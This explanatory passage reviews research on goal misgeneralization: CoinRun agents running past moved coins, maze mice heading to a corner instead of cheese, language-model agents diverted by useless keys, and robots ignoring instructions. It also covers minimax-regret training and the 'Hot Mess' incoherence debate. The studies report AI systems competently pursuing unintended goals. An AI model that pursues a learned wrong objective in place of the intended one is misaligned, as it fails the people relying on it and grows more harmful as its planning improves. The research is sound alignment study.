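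This definition covers networks that have no internal objective, but, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't predict which goal a network will learn. Knowing the internal objective would help with prediction, but only if the planner's model of the world is accurate. A planner that wrongly predicts that a door will open may end up somewhere that serves none of its objectives.

### Coins, keys and shields

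*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end in training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

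Such an agent still collects many coins, because they are often on its path. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate well above zero is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned the right goal.

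The other experiments by Langosco and colleagues produced different wrong goals. A mouse trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

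Two parts of one agent can learn different goals. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how good each situation was. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through this wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

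Running an agent for longer can be enough to expose a wrong goal. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes did not have this problem. A learned planner could have a similar problem on longer tasks, because the later stages may contain situations that never occur in short ones.

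Another agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than random behaviour, even though its input included the negative rewards. This was a competent failure. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was an incompetent failure. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

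### Cheese in the corner

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many training levels must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. They used a maze in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. In most training levels, the cheese was in the top left corner. In a share α of levels, it was elsewhere, so going to the corner was usually the wrong choice.

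Their first theorem shows why rare levels may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average is within ε of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each level that separates the goals and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α, the share of levels that separate the goals. If α is 1% and ε is 2%, training can stop while the mouse still always goes to the corner.

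The second theorem concerns *regret*, the amount by which a mouse falls short of the best possible result in a level:

regret = best possible reward − reward achieved

*Minimax regret* training searches for the behaviour with the lowest maximum regret across all levels. Because the mouse can see the level, some behaviour has zero regret everywhere. A mouse within ε of this ideal has at most ε regret in every level, however rare that level was in training. A mouse that ignores the cheese can't meet this standard, because its regret is large wherever the cheese is far from the corner.

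Ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended one. The regret-based methods kept a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. All of these methods avoided the wrong goal when only 1% of levels distinguished the two goals, and some needed even fewer. The threshold depends on the task. In a second environment, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, agents trained the ordinary way learned to go to the cheese instead of the dish when only 1% of levels distinguished the two. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly improved the result.

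Regret-based training first has to find levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one. One method that edited levels could prevent the wrong goal even when the original training set had no such levels, if its edits could create them. But regret depends on the best possible reward, which is usually unknown, so practical methods estimate it from the best result so far. With such estimates, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in a version of the keys and chests task, because the agent rarely achieved a high reward by chance. Regret-based training also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels.

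These experiments are good evidence that the architecture doesn't determine the goal. The same kind of network learned to go to the corner or to the cheese, depending on which levels it trained on.

Earlier training can also affect which goals an agent prefers. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including shapes and a colour that the agent had never seen. They gave each object a score for each agent, and in 89.73% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' choices were therefore fairly coherent, although training had never required them to choose between these objects. Agents were still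 attracted to features of the first object after training on the second, and reversing the order of training could change their final preferences.

### Language-model agents

A language model usually receives its goal in words, but other cues can still influence its behavior. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, the prompt contained ten examples in which a model called Gopher asked for the values of two unknown variables before calculating an answer. When Gopher then had to calculate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

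*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on grids written as text. The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew from 7×7 to 15×15, which is a failure of planning. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to have favoured a fixed location or direction. Probes also recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate location of the goal.

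But a useless object could divert the model. When the researchers added a key to a grid without doors, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. In another grid, one of two equally short routes contained a key, and the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% without the key. This effect is weaker than the wrong goals in CoinRun, because the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs on the grid without doors. The model may have learned from other text that keys are usually worth collecting, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

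Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by acting inconsistently. They ran models many times on the same tasks and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, which stays the same across runs, and variance, which changes. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence increased with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions. The researchers also trained transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger transformers reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps.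 The researchers conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's argument switches between this technical measure and the ordinary meaning of incoherence. The two can differ. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%, although the model has become more accurate and more consistent. The paper's tasks also didn't include pairs of goals that call for the same behavior in training but different behavior later. The results are therefore evidence about how reliably these 2025 models pursue a goal over many steps, but little evidence about which goal a model would pursue in a new situation.

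### Can structure rule out a wrong goal?

Although matching the update step doesn't determine which goal a network learns, other features of the network might make some wrong goals hard to learn. A convolution applies the same weights at every square, so it has no direct way to represent "row 1, column 1", but it could still recognize a corner from the outer walls. If the network also treated all rotations of the maze alike, it couldn't distinguish the top left corner from the other three. Similarly, a graph network that ignores node labels can't learn "go to node 7", but it could still learn "go to the farthest node".

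These conclusions follow from the symmetries, but the cheese experiments don't test them. The network in those experiments also had a dense layer, which can use different weights for different positions, so it could represent the corner directly. Symmetry between positions wouldn't help with the dish either, because the dish is an object that can be anywhere.

It is also hard to predict which visible features a network will use. The agents in Brown and Young's study generally followed shape more than colour, as other work on convolutional networks would suggest. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of cases. Both studies used convolutional networks that took images of mazes as input, so this broad type of architecture doesn't determine whether an agent will follow shape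 or colour.

Designers can also give the network its goal as an explicit input. Many robots now run on *vision-language-action models*, which receive camera images and a written instruction. But a network can ignore an input it doesn't need in training. *LangForce* (2026) reports a success rate of 47.8% for such a model on 24 tasks, and 44.6% for a version that never received the instruction. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the image usually revealed the task. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot carried out its usual task even when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. When the researchers removed the target object, the robot still grasped at the place where the object had been.

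In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways a model can fail to pursue the requested goal. They tested six models after swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models almost always reached for the place where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. When the researchers left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, three models still went to the original object's location. The other three mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training, which suggests that they used the instruction mainly to recall a location.

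In π0.5, information from the instruction can reach the robot's actions directly or through the image. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model had therefore learned to find the object, but the direct route often interfered. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would hardly have revealed the conflict.

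This is the best evidence here that structure can affect the goal, because changing only the connections changed where the robot reached. But the researchers had to work out which connection carried the shortcut, and the robot still missed the moved object in most attempts. They then strengthened the route through the image as well as suppressing the direct one, which raised successful reaches on a benchmark with moved objects from 22.0% to 52.6% and completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) instead adds a loss during training that makes visual clues to the task less reliable, which encourages the model to use the instruction.

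A planner can also include a separate evaluator that checks its targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an evaluator reduces goal misgeneralization by rejecting targets that the agent can't reach. That should help with impossible targets, but a feasibility check alone would still accept the corner of a maze, which is easy to reach.

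### Competent and incompetent failure

If planning and goals can generalize separately, a planner on a larger problem has four possible outcomes:

| | Planning extrapolates | Planning does not extrapolate |
|---|---|---|
| Right goal | reaches the intended destination | gets lost or stuck |
| Wrong goal | efficiently reaches the wrong destination | gets lost or stuck, which may hide the wrong goal |

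Langosco and colleagues showed in a small grid world that behaviour can be used to tell the two kinds of failure apart. They tested whether a path was better explained by an agent heading for some square or by a fixed set of responses with no goal. For a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced it. The probability was 0.07 for a memorized route that failed from a new starting point. The method requires a list of possible goals, and the computation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

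Matching the architecture more closely to the algorithm should reduce failures from poor planning, but it can make a wrong goal more consequential. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues similarly that if a planner has learned the wrong reward, a more accurate learned model of the world lets it pursue the wrong outcome more competently. For example, cutting the chance of a fatal error per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of completing a 100-step route from about 37% to about 90%, whether the route leads to the cheese or to the corner.

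Experiments support each half of this prediction separately. Some well-matched networks plan correctly on much larger problems, and capable agents can pursue the wrong goal when the situation changes. Combining the two is still an inference, because the cheese experiments moved the goal without also testing how well different architectures handle larger mazes. A direct test would train several architectures on small mazes with the reward always in one corner, then move the reward in much larger mazes. The networks that plan best at that size should reach the empty corner most often. If they went to the reward instead, their structure would be constraining the goal more than predicted.
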